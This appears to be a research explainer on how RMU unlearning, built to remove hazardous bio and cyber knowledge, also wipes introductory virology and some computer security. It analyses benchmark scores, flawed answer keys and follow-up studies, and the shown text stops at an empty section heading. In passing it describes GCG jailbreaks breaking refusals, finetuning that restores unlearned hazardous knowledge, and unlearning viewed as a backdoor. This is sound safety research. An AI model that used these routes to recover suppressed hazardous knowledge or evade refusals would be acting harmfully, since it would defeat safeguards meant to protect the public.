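# How RMU unlearning damages benign knowledge of virology and computer security

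## What is RMU, and what was it meant to keep?

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a 2024 method for removing knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from a language model. It also removes knowledge of introductory virology and much of computer security. This damage is easy to overlook because the model's overall score on a broad test of general knowledge drops by only one or two points, and its college biology score falls only slightly.

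*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, an unlearning method, together with a new test of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea first drew attention because of privacy law. If a company has to delete a person's data, a model trained on that data should lose it too. Retraining from scratch without the data would do this cleanly but costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper edits with roughly the same effect. Most earlier methods erase particular records or facts. Li and colleagues wanted to erase a whole area of expertise using samples of text about it, without training on the questions that would later test the result.

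### Why remove knowledge instead of refusing to share it

Developers mainly guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training leaves the knowledge inside the model, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the refusal) can bring it out. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a customer who is allowed to finetune the model (train it further) may put the material back. Li and colleagues propose unlearning as a last step before a company offers its model to the public, so that a jailbreak would bring out little dangerous knowledge.

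They illustrated this with Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, and an automated attack called GCG, which searches for a string of nonsense characters that breaks a refusal when added to a prompt. The original model refused two hazardous requests, one biological and one about hacking, and GCG broke both refusals in fewer than 50 search steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. This was only a demonstration on two prompts. The protection also depends on keeping the model's weights private. When they finetuned Mistral-7B on hacking text after unlearning, its score on the hazardous cyber questions recovered. They concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

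Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Defenders, for example, need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues suggest that companies serve the unlearned model to everyone and the original to approved users such as security professionals and virology researchers. That helps people with credentials, but a student who wants to know what a retrovirus is would get the unlearned model, so what the method keeps matters a good deal to that student.

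### The two tests

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them after listing the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, the steps run from choosing an agent to designing, building and testing it, and in cybersecurity from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. About 1,240 of the cybersecurity questions are about the same step, finding a weakness and writing code that exploits it.

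A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to such facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. This is why the name includes "proxy". Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a smaller open model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

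MMLU was the benchmark for the knowledge that a model should keep. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues compiled it from practice exams and other free online material (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). It has 14,079 test questions across 57 subjects, with at least 100 per subject. A subject with 100 questions makes up about 0.7% of the total, so a model could drop to guessing on it and lose less than one percentage point overall.

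Four of the subjects are closely related to the hazardous material: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. Virology includes epidemiology, coronaviruses, retroviruses and herpesviruses. Computer security includes cryptography, malware, side channels and fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected input until it fails. One sample question asks why antivirus software would not have detected an attack through Heartbleed, a well-known software bug.

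Li and colleagues score both tests in the same way. The prompt gives a question and four options and ends with the word "Answer:". The evaluation software then takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most likely to come next. This method produces an answer even from a model that would write gibberish if left to continue freely. Guessing yields 25%, the chance level, so a model that has lost a subject completely should score around that on it, not zero.

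Errors in MMLU's virology questions affect every score on them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) checked 100 of these questions and found errors in 57, most often a wrong answer in the key. Leading models of the time scored about 60% on this sample, and about 90% on the questions without errors. Since guessing scores about 25%, the usable range on MMLU virology is about 35 points, compared with 75 on a sound test, and a fall of 25 points covers most of it.

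### What should stay and what should go

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, with examples from both fields.

| Level | Biology | Computer security | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What mitochondria do | What ransomware is | Keep as much as possible |
| Expert-level precursors | Reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses | Reverse engineering of software | Remove |
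| Weapons knowledge | A recipe for smallpox | The means to attack a power grid | Disappears along with the precursors |

WMDP tests the middle level, the precursors to weapons knowledge, and RMU is meant to remove it. The reasoning is that weapons knowledge depends on the precursors, so a model that has lost them should be of little use for the weapon. WMDP's questions mainly cover offensive topics, because a model that had lost, say, biosafety protocols would be less useful to people with good intentions.

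The boundary between the first two levels is hard to draw in virology. WMDP classes 228 of its biology questions, or 18%, as dual-use virology, so RMU was meant to remove some knowledge of virology. The cyber part likewise has 271 questions classed as background knowledge. RMU was meant to keep introductory virology and general computer security, and Li and colleagues describe the loss of this knowledge as unlearning too much. They count college biology and college computer science as retained.

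The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry. They used the 408 chemistry questions only for measurement, because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### How RMU works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, from the vectors of the layer below. These vectors are the model's activations. RMU corrupts the activations at one early layer whenever the text is hazardous, so the later layers have nothing usable to work from.

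Training begins with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference and the other changes. The program draws a vector **u** with random entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1 and holds it fixed from then on. The forget loss measures how far the changing model's activations on hazardous text lie from a stretched copy of that vector:

L_forget = average over tokens t in the forget text of ‖M_updated(t) − c·**u**‖²

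Here M_updated(t) is the activation for token t at the chosen layer of the model being trained, c scales **u**, and the squared double bars denote squared distance. As training lowers this loss, the activations for all hazardous tokens move towards the same distant point, whatever the tokens mean.

Nothing in the forget loss stops the same thing from happening to harmless text. The retain loss does that work, by measuring how far the changing model has drifted from the frozen one on text that stands for everything else:

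L_retain = average over tokens t in the retain text of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

RMU minimises a weighted sum of the two:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and a retain weight α of 1200. If the original activations are short compared with 6.5, the forget loss starts at roughly 6.5², or 42. With a weight of 1200, an average squared drift of only 0.035 on the retain text adds the same amount to the total loss. The loss therefore heavily penalizes drift on the retain text but does not directly penalize drift on any other text. The larger models needed different values: layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B, and layer 7, c = 300 and α = 1600 for Mixtral-8x7B.

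Training changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two below it. In Zephyr-7B, these are layers 5, 6 and 7. Within them, it changes only the MLP blocks, which process each token separately and which the authors believe store the model's knowledge. Updates on biology text alternate with updates on cybersecurity text. Training is short, and the authors tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates.

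The first release used a method called CUT, which pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* describes this release for a general audience. Further experiments showed that the direction made no difference and that the effect came from the increase in the activations' length, so the novice direction was replaced with a random one and the method was renamed RMU. The first release also had a larger set of questions, and its scores do not match the later ones.

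Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer an explanation of why this disables a model. Suppose every hazardous token reaches the chosen layer as c·**u** plus a small random error. The later layers then receive the same input each time except for the error, so the ratings for the next token behave like noise around a fixed value. The derivation assumes that unlearning has worked almost perfectly and replaces the later layers with a linear approximation. The paper's measurement is more persuasive. On the 3,260 biology and cyber questions of WMDP, the highest rating that Zephyr-7B gave to any next token was generally lower after RMU, which means the model had become less confident in what it wrote.

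The same account explains why GCG fails. The attack chooses which characters to swap by calculating how each swap would change the output. If the activations hardly depend on the tokens any more, that calculation barely distinguishes one swap from another. The attack can therefore fail while the knowledge is still stored in the weights, which fits the recovery after finetuning.

Dang and colleagues also found that RMU works only if c exceeds the usual length of the activations. With c fixed at 6.5, it worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10. From layer 11 onwards, the activations were already longer than 6.5, training left their length unchanged, and the forget loss did not converge. Raising c removes more hazardous knowledge but also lowers the MMLU score considerably.

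### The text that defines "hazardous" and "harmless"

RMU's only information about what to remove and what to keep comes from two collections of text, the forget set and the retain set. None of the three formulas includes a fact or a subject.

For biology, the forget set consists of the papers from PubMed, a biomedical literature database, that the question writers had used for WMDP. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction", "network sniffing" and "fuzzing". Fuzzing is also a topic in MMLU's computer security subject. They then had Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content on offensive hacking, and kept those rated 9 or 10. They instructed the model to treat a passage about hacking as unrelated if it lacked enough detail for someone to act on, even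 if it came from a textbook. Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark*, the online collection of the released data, lists about 24,500 entries for biology and about 1,000 for cybersecurity.

RMU's developers also prepared matching retain sets. One held papers from across general biology, excluding those in the forget set and any that matched keywords from the hazardous topics. The other held GitHub passages on data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming. They published both sets for others to try but used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU performed better when the retain text was clearly different in content from the forget text, because similar text tended to reteach the model what it had just unlearned. However, Wikitext contains little that would help RMU separate hazardous virology from ordinary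 virology. Researchers have largely kept using it. Dang and colleagues trained on the same material, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs the WMDP documents with Wikitext and uses RMU as a baseline.

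## How much benign knowledge did RMU remove?

RMU removed nearly all the virology knowledge detectable with MMLU in two of the three models Li and colleagues tested. It removed between 40% and 64% of the computer security knowledge in all three. Most of the college biology knowledge remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Test | Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
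|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU virology | 166 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 100 | 65 → 45 | 84 → 46 | 80 → 58 |
| MMLU college biology | 144 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

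Li and colleagues' own verdict on the losses in virology and computer security is that the method "unlearns too much".

### The loss measured from chance level

Zephyr's virology score fell by about half, which sounds as if the model kept the other half of what it knew. But only the part of the score above the 25% chance level is evidence of knowledge. Zephyr had 27.4 points above chance and lost 26.5 of them, or 97%. The same calculation for the other scores gives these losses:

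| Share of the above-chance score lost | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| MMLU virology | 97% | 108% | 63% |
| MMLU computer security | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| MMLU college biology | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| All of MMLU | 3% | 4% | 3% |

Yi's loss exceeds 100% because its score ended below chance. It answered 37 of the 166 virology questions correctly. Guessing would give about 41 or 42, and a gap that small can easily arise by chance.

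In Zephyr and Yi, RMU removed introductory virology about as thoroughly as the hazardous biology it targeted. Mixtral lost a similar share of WMDP biology to the other two models but kept more than a third of its virology. In computer security, all three models lost a much smaller share of the general subject than of the hazardous questions, so RMU partly separated the two.

These percentages measure test performance, which only roughly reflects knowledge. A model with partial knowledge of a topic can still rule out two of the four options.

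### Why the average barely moved

Zephyr gave 87 correct virology answers before unlearning and 43 afterwards, a loss of 44. In computer security it lost 20. Together that is 64 answers out of 14,042, which lowers the MMLU score by 0.46 points. (The total is Gema and colleagues' count, slightly below the 14,079 in the original MMLU paper.)

This assumes that every question counts equally. Li and colleagues ran their tests with a public program, lm-evaluation-harness. Its current documentation, *Groups & Benchmarks*, describes the MMLU total as weighted this way, so a subject with 200 questions counts for more than one with 50. If all 57 subjects had equal weight, the two losses would still lower the total by only 0.8 points.

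Zephyr's overall score fell by one point, or roughly 140 correct answers. Virology and computer security make up less than 2% of the questions but account for nearly half of that drop. They account for about a third of the drop in Yi's score and in Mixtral's. On the other 55 subjects, Zephyr lost a net 76 or so correct answers, about one for every 180 questions.

The total MMLU score doesn't show whether a loss is spread evenly or concentrated in a few subjects. After RMU, Zephyr missed 44 more virology questions. A one-point drop spread evenly across MMLU would have made it miss only one or two more.

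### How far to trust scores on so few questions

Taking the highest-rated letter as the answer involves no chance, so the uncertainty comes from the questions. A different set of 144 college biology questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives a standard error of

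SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. At 50% correct, this comes to 5 points for a subject with 100 questions and 3.9 points for virology's 166. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works out nearly the same figure, 4 points, for a programming test with 164 questions.

To compare two scores, Miller squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured loss should then contain the true loss about 95% of the time. For Zephyr, this gives:

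| Subject | Measured loss | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 26.5 points | 5.2 | 16 to 37 |
| Computer security | 20 points | 6.9 | 6 to 34 |
| College biology | 4.9 points | 5.6 | −6 to 16 |

The virology loss is far too large for the choice of questions to explain. The computer security loss is also real, but it could well be a quarter or three quarters rather than half. The results for Yi and Mixtral support both findings. Across the three models, all six losses in these two subjects are at least 2.9 standard errors.

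In college biology, by contrast, Zephyr gave seven fewer correct answers, Yi seven fewer and Mixtral two fewer. All three scores fell, which suggests a small loss, but none fell by enough to establish one. A moderate loss is also possible, since the interval for Zephyr extends to a loss of 16 points.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their results question by question. This is more precise because the models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the uncertainty cancels out. But it requires the individual answers, which can't be recovered from the published totals. If Zephyr newly missed seven college biology questions and newly got none right, the standard error would be only 1.8 points and the loss would be convincing. If it newly missed 17 and newly got 10 right, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the loss could easily be noise.

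The original Zephyr's scores are more direct evidence that a difference of seven answers means little. Li and colleagues tested the model for both releases of their paper. It scored 65.3% on college biology in the first release and 68.1% in the later one, a difference of four answers with no unlearning involved. Its virology score was 52.4% both times.

None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs, and a different random vector might do somewhat more or less damage. The results agree across three quite different models, which is some reassurance.

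### The faulty answer key in virology

A more awkward problem is that many of MMLU's virology questions are flawed. Gema and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that 33 had a wrong answer marked as correct. Another 16 had an unclear question or unclear options, four had no correct answer and four had more than one. The other subjects had far fewer flawed questions, with three per 100 in both computer security and college computer science, and two in college biology. The virology questions were also difficult to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.67 for virology, compared with 0.96 for formal logic.

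Errors in the virology questions lowered GPT-4's scores. In Gema and colleagues' data, it scored 60% on virology overall and 86% on the questions without errors. Li and colleagues included GPT-4 as an upper bound, but it scored only 58.2% on virology, barely above the original Yi model's 57.2%.

Even a test this poor can support a conclusion about virology, because a wrong answer key mostly hides the loss of knowledge. On a question with a wrong key, a model that knows the subject picks the true answer and gets no credit, while a model that guesses gets credit a quarter of the time. Forgetting therefore raises the score on these questions, which offsets part of the fall on the others.

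A rough calculation shows how much. Let a be the share of questions on which a model picks the truly correct option, and w the share with a wrong key. Suppose that wrong keys are equally common on easy and hard questions, and that the model spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options. The reported score s is then

s = (1 − w)·a + w·(1 − a)/3

which can be rearranged as

s − 25% = (1 − 4w/3)·(a − 25%)

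When w is 0.33, the factor in front is 0.56, so the faulty key shrinks every score's distance from chance to 56% of its true size. As a check, GPT-4's accuracy of 86% on sound questions predicts a reported score of 59%, which lies between the two measured scores.

For Zephyr, the formula turns a reported fall of 26.5 points, from 52.4% to 25.9%, into a true fall of about 47 points, from about 74% to 27%. The share of the above-chance score that was lost stays at 97%, because the key shrinks that score by the same factor before and after unlearning. The 47 points are only approximate because the calculation leaves out the other 24 flawed questions in the sample. Scoring the unlearned models on the 43 sound questions alone would be a direct test, though a small one.

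### The first version and three older methods

CUT, the forerunner of RMU in the paper's first release, produced the same pattern. Li and colleagues compared it on Zephyr with three existing unlearning methods. LLMU trains the model away from the forget text and towards random responses to it, while using ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. SCRUB alternates between making the model's predictions differ from the original model's on the forget text and making them match on the retain text. SSD finds weights that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text and shrinks them. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

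| Zephyr-7B, first release | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science | All of MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 | 63 | 65.3 | 50 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 50 | 54.2 | 45 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 62 | 53.5 | 49 | 51.9 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 40.4 | 55 | 48.6 | 38 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
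| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 50 | 64.6 | 47 | 57.0 | 7.20 |

CUT lowered the virology score to chance and removed about a third of the above-chance score in computer security, but it gave only one fewer correct answer in college biology. The three older methods preserved more virology knowledge, but only because they removed less of the hazardous knowledge overall. LLMU lowered the WMDP biology score by 6 points and the overall MMLU score by 13. SCRUB did best of the three, but it still lost 12 points in college biology and left WMDP biology at 43%.

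The MMLU average was a good way to detect the damage from older methods, which was spread across subjects. It hardly changes under CUT and RMU because their damage is concentrated in a few small subjects.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to the older methods. SCRUB and SSD were developed for image classification, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They note that SCRUB is known to perform badly without most of the relevant training data, which it lacked here. They also report a second set of SCRUB scores in the same release, with 53.7% on MMLU, 7.09 on MT-Bench and 45.2% on WMDP biology. Those scores make SCRUB more competitive, though still far behind CUT at removing hazardous knowledge.

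CUT's results on Yi also complicate the claim that general computer science knowledge survives. Yi's college computer science score fell from 67% to 52% on 100 questions, a drop of a little over two standard errors. College biology fell from 88.2% to 81.9%, virology from 56.6% to 27.7%, and computer security from 84% to 46%.

### The same damage in law

Li and colleagues also used RMU on Zephyr to remove ordinary school and university subjects, using textbooks as the forget text. These experiments show whether the damage to neighbouring subjects is limited to hazardous topics or to one badly made set of questions.

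Using RMU to unlearn international and professional law lowered the model's score on those subjects from 56.7% to 27.8%. Its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. The model answered 37 fewer of the 108 jurisprudence questions correctly and lost about three quarters of its score above chance. Gema and colleagues found one flawed question in 100 in this subject.

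RMU did better with economics. Removing high-school micro- and macroeconomics lowered the score on those subjects from 60.2% to 27.3%, while econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%, a loss of five answers. RMU can therefore reduce the target score almost to chance while leaving a related subject largely intact.

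## Why does the damage fall on the nearest subjects?

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the retain set, Wikitext, because nothing in it distinguishes hazardous virology from ordinary virology. The biology and computing sets they left out of training might have provided that distinction.

Li and colleagues did use those biology and computing sets for one check, though RMU never trained on them. While training Yi-34B with RMU, they tracked the length of the model's activations. It rose sharply on hazardous text after about 200 updates but stayed close to the original model's on the biology and computing text. General biology knowledge apparently survives without direct protection, which fits the college biology scores. But they had used keywords to keep the hazardous topics out of the biology papers, so the check is weak evidence about ordinary virology.

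The forget set probably contributes as well. Its biology half consists of research papers, and a paper on a dangerous virus usually also explains what the virus is and what disease it causes. The forget loss averages over every token, so it targets these explanations along with the hazardous parts. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tried to write harmless questions from keywords in 200 of the papers. They kept only 105 of 1,000 questions after discarding invalid ones and any that the papers could answer, and they attributed the high rejection rate to the amount of benign text in the papers. The cybersecurity forget set had less benign text because its filter rejected textbook passages without practical detail, which may partly explain why RMU damaged knowledge of computer security less than knowledge of virology.

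### How unlearning one text changes another

Even a perfectly clean forget set would probably do some damage, because the same weights process every text. A toy example with made-up numbers illustrates this. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the hazardous text gives it the input **f** = (1, 0). A training step that moves the output for **f** by some vector **v** adds the matrix **vf**ᵀ to W. The output for any other input **x** then moves by

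ΔW**x** = **v**(**f**·**x**)

The dot product **f**·**x** measures how closely the two inputs point in the same direction. If both have length 1, it is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Text | Input | Overlap with **f** | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | (1, 0) | 1 | **v** |
| Benign neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8**v** |
| Distant | (0, 1) | 0 | None |

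If the retain set contains only distant text, the retain loss stays at zero while the neighbour moves 80% as far as the hazardous text. Adding the neighbour to the retain set helps, but protecting it can conflict with protecting the distant text. The update **vw**ᵀ with **w** = (1, −4/3) moves the hazardous text by **v** and leaves the neighbour in place, but it moves the distant text by −4/3 **v**. With only two dimensions, no update can move the hazardous text and keep both of the others in place. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which makes such an update much easier to find, but the more the hazardous text overlaps with the text to be kept, the less an update can change one without changing the other. This conflict may explain why Li and colleagues found that similar retain text weakened the unlearning.

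Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a similar overlap between real facts. They calculated the weight changes that would make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and compared their direction with that of the changes for other facts. By this measure, the changes for Paris would also make the model unlearn that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly, though the figure doesn't count wrong answers. Sondej and Yang attribute the overlap to the model's activations, which were very similar across facts because they mostly represent general information. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured actual damage and found that the closer a retained text's activations were to those of the forget set, the more the model's output on that text deteriorated after unlearning.

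Texts can be close in wording as well as in subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which unlearning did the most damage to questions with syntax similar to the unlearned ones. Unlearning the birth date of the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi could therefore affect a question about when Donald Trump was born. Those experiments unlearned questions and answers, whereas RMU trains on papers and code, so shared vocabulary probably matters more for RMU than the form of a question.

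*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RMU trains the model to link tokens from the forget set with disrupted activations, so a single such token in a harmless question can be enough to spoil the answer. Introductory virology questions can hardly avoid these tokens, because they share vocabulary with the virology papers in the forget set.

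### How the damage fades with distance

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage spreads from the hazardous biology. They reduced the WMDP biology questions to 584 topics and ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each. A language model then extracted facts from every article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, which produced 352,961 different questions. An article's rank serves as its distance from the topic. For influenza B virus, the ranking looks like this:

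| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Above 500 | Lists of films, Berkeley DB (database software) |

The ranking is rough. For example, the article it places closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name. Rinberg and colleagues asked paid workers which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one topic was in the top ten and the other was distant, but agreement fell to chance when both were distant.

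Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. All eight did the most damage close to the target. Accuracy was higher farther from the target, though some loss remained beyond rank 50. RMU's damage grew steadily over eight saved stages of training. The damage from ELM, which trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge, partly reversed in later stages. They also ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, and ELM on three more models. ELM's curve was nearly identical on all four of its models, which suggests that its shape depends more on the method than on the model.

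The models did much better on the closest neighbouring topics than on the WMDP questions themselves, and Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning is very localised. This result seems to conflict with the MMLU scores, where RMU reduced Zephyr's and Yi's virology scores to chance level.

Differences between the tests could explain this. RippleBench's questions come from Wikipedia, as does RMU's usual retain set, so an RMU model may do unusually well on them. MMLU's questions come largely from practice exams. RippleBench's nearest topics include toxins and the history of attacks, so their average accuracy can stay fairly high even if accuracy on viruses falls sharply. Its questions may also be easier to answer without specialist knowledge. On a subset chosen to be easy, workers who weren't shown the underlying facts answered 48% correctly, even though they chose "I don't know" about a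 quarter of the time.

RippleBench also differs in its answer key, where the correct answer is C 44% of the time and B 38%. Random guessing still scores 25%, but a model that has lost its knowledge of a subject can score 44% by always picking C. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between the original and unlearned models, since both answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letters the model tends to pick, and RMU may well change that, because it gives the later layers almost the same input for every hazardous question. RippleBench is therefore better evidence that damage fades with distance from the target than of how much virology knowledge survives right next to it.

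Unlearning methods other than RMU produce the same pattern. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested three such methods on two models, separately unlearning each of 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages from ten subject areas. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the unlearned passages, less on other passages from the same subject area and least on passages from other areas.

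Llama-3.1-8B was given multiple-choice questions to check whether it had also lost usable knowledge after gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget text badly. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the unlearned passages, 3.6 points on the rest of the same area and 2.9 points on other areas. The last two figures are close, so most of the collateral damage was spread across all subjects. RMU's damage is much more concentrated, probably because RMU has a retain loss that protects distant text and gradient ascent has none.

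Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning, mainly by comparing the forget text with the test text on measures such as similarity. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained 82% of the variation in damage in areas it had not been trained on.

### Losses that multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice score can understate the damage a user would see. Ko and colleagues asked the RMU version of Zephyr released by Li and colleagues their 105 harmless questions and let it answer in its own words. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 afterwards, and 46% of the answers received a 1, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by only about one point.

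Ko and colleagues trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. It found another 75 questions, and 98.7% of the answers to them received a 1. Because the questions were selected this way, that figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, but the failures include very basic requests, such as how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. The search could have found questions on any subject, but those it found were similar in meaning to the original 105. Ko and colleagues suggest that this is because RMU's damage is concentrated in one specialised field.

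*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Overall scores fell only modestly after RMU, but the model again lost benign knowledge that those scores didn't reveal.

### Does shared structure cause the damage?

Entanglement, the degree to which two areas of knowledge share structure inside the model, should matter more than how similar their texts look, because a model can process similar-looking texts differently. If ordinary and hazardous virology rely on the same internal features, damaging one should damage the other. A better retain set might reduce the harm, but entanglement would limit the reduction.

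Researchers had long suspected this, but earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method and kept the model the same. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model and kept the data and methods the same. They trained six models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. One was trained normally. For the other five, they used selective gradient masking to keep biology separate from other knowledge during 20% to 100% of the training steps. By three different measures, biology was less entangled with other knowledge in the models that had more of this training, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

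They then unlearned biology from all six models. For the same amount of forgetting, RMU made the least entangled models lose about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the ordinary model lost, measured by how much worse they became at predicting other articles. The difference was also about fourfold for a form of gradient ascent, but only 1.3-fold for a method that pushes the weights away from their original values. The RMU results didn't follow the order of entanglement exactly, since the model with 20% special training did about as well as the least entangled ones.

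Wybitul and colleagues also tested the models on the nearest subjects, using articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment that none of the methods had used in training. With gradient ascent, the ordinary model again suffered about four times as much damage as the least entangled ones. With RMU, the results overlapped with no clear order, perhaps because the losses were too small to tell the models apart.

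These articles are the closest parallel to MMLU virology, which is related to the target and largely unprotected by the retain set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that entanglement adds to collateral damage in general, but weaker evidence that it explains the virology loss. The models were also very small, and Wybitul and colleagues unlearned all of biology, whereas unlearning for WMDP has to separate hazardous virology from benign virology. They acknowledge that their special training may have changed more than entanglement.

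### Is the knowledge erased or only blocked?

A model that writes gibberish about virology may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but be unable to use it. Because RMU changes only three layers, Li and colleagues suspected that some of the knowledge remains. They tested this for the hazardous knowledge by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answers to WMDP questions from the model's activations. After training on half the questions, the probe did only slightly better than guessing on the other half, whichever layer the activations came from. They took this as a sign that RMU doesn't just hide the knowledge superficially.

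The probe's results are good evidence that the model doesn't compute the answer internally and then fail to output it. But the probe can't detect knowledge still stored in the later layers if those layers no longer receive usable input.

The recovery of hazardous cyber knowledge after finetuning is also ambiguous, because the hacking text may have taught the model some answers afresh. Sondej and Yang cite experiments by Deeb and Roger (2024) in which supposedly unlearned facts returned after training on unrelated facts. They suggest that unlearning hazardous biology disrupts many benign biological concepts, and that training on ordinary biology restores these concepts and makes the hazardous facts that depend on them accessible again. In Sondej and Yang's own experiments, forgetting was usually reversible if it happened after the model had begun to get measurably worse on retained text, and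 it lasted if it happened before. The backdoor account of Dang and colleagues also implies that unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they erase it.

Much of the lost virology may therefore still be in the model. This is an inference, because the recovery experiments measured whether the targeted facts returned, not whether introductory virology did. Blocked knowledge is as useless as erased knowledge to a student who asks what a retrovirus is, but it should be easier for a developer to restore. If hazardous facts depend on the same concepts, the repair could restore those facts too.

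## Can the neighbouring knowledge be spared?

The neighbouring knowledge can be partly spared. Some methods published since RMU preserve more of a model's general biology knowledge than RMU does, and one preserves nearly all of it. There is much less evidence about virology. Most researchers have tested general biology, the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text or the overall MMLU score, and a model could do well on all three without being able to answer basic virology questions, such as what a retrovirus is.

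### Changing the forget and retain text

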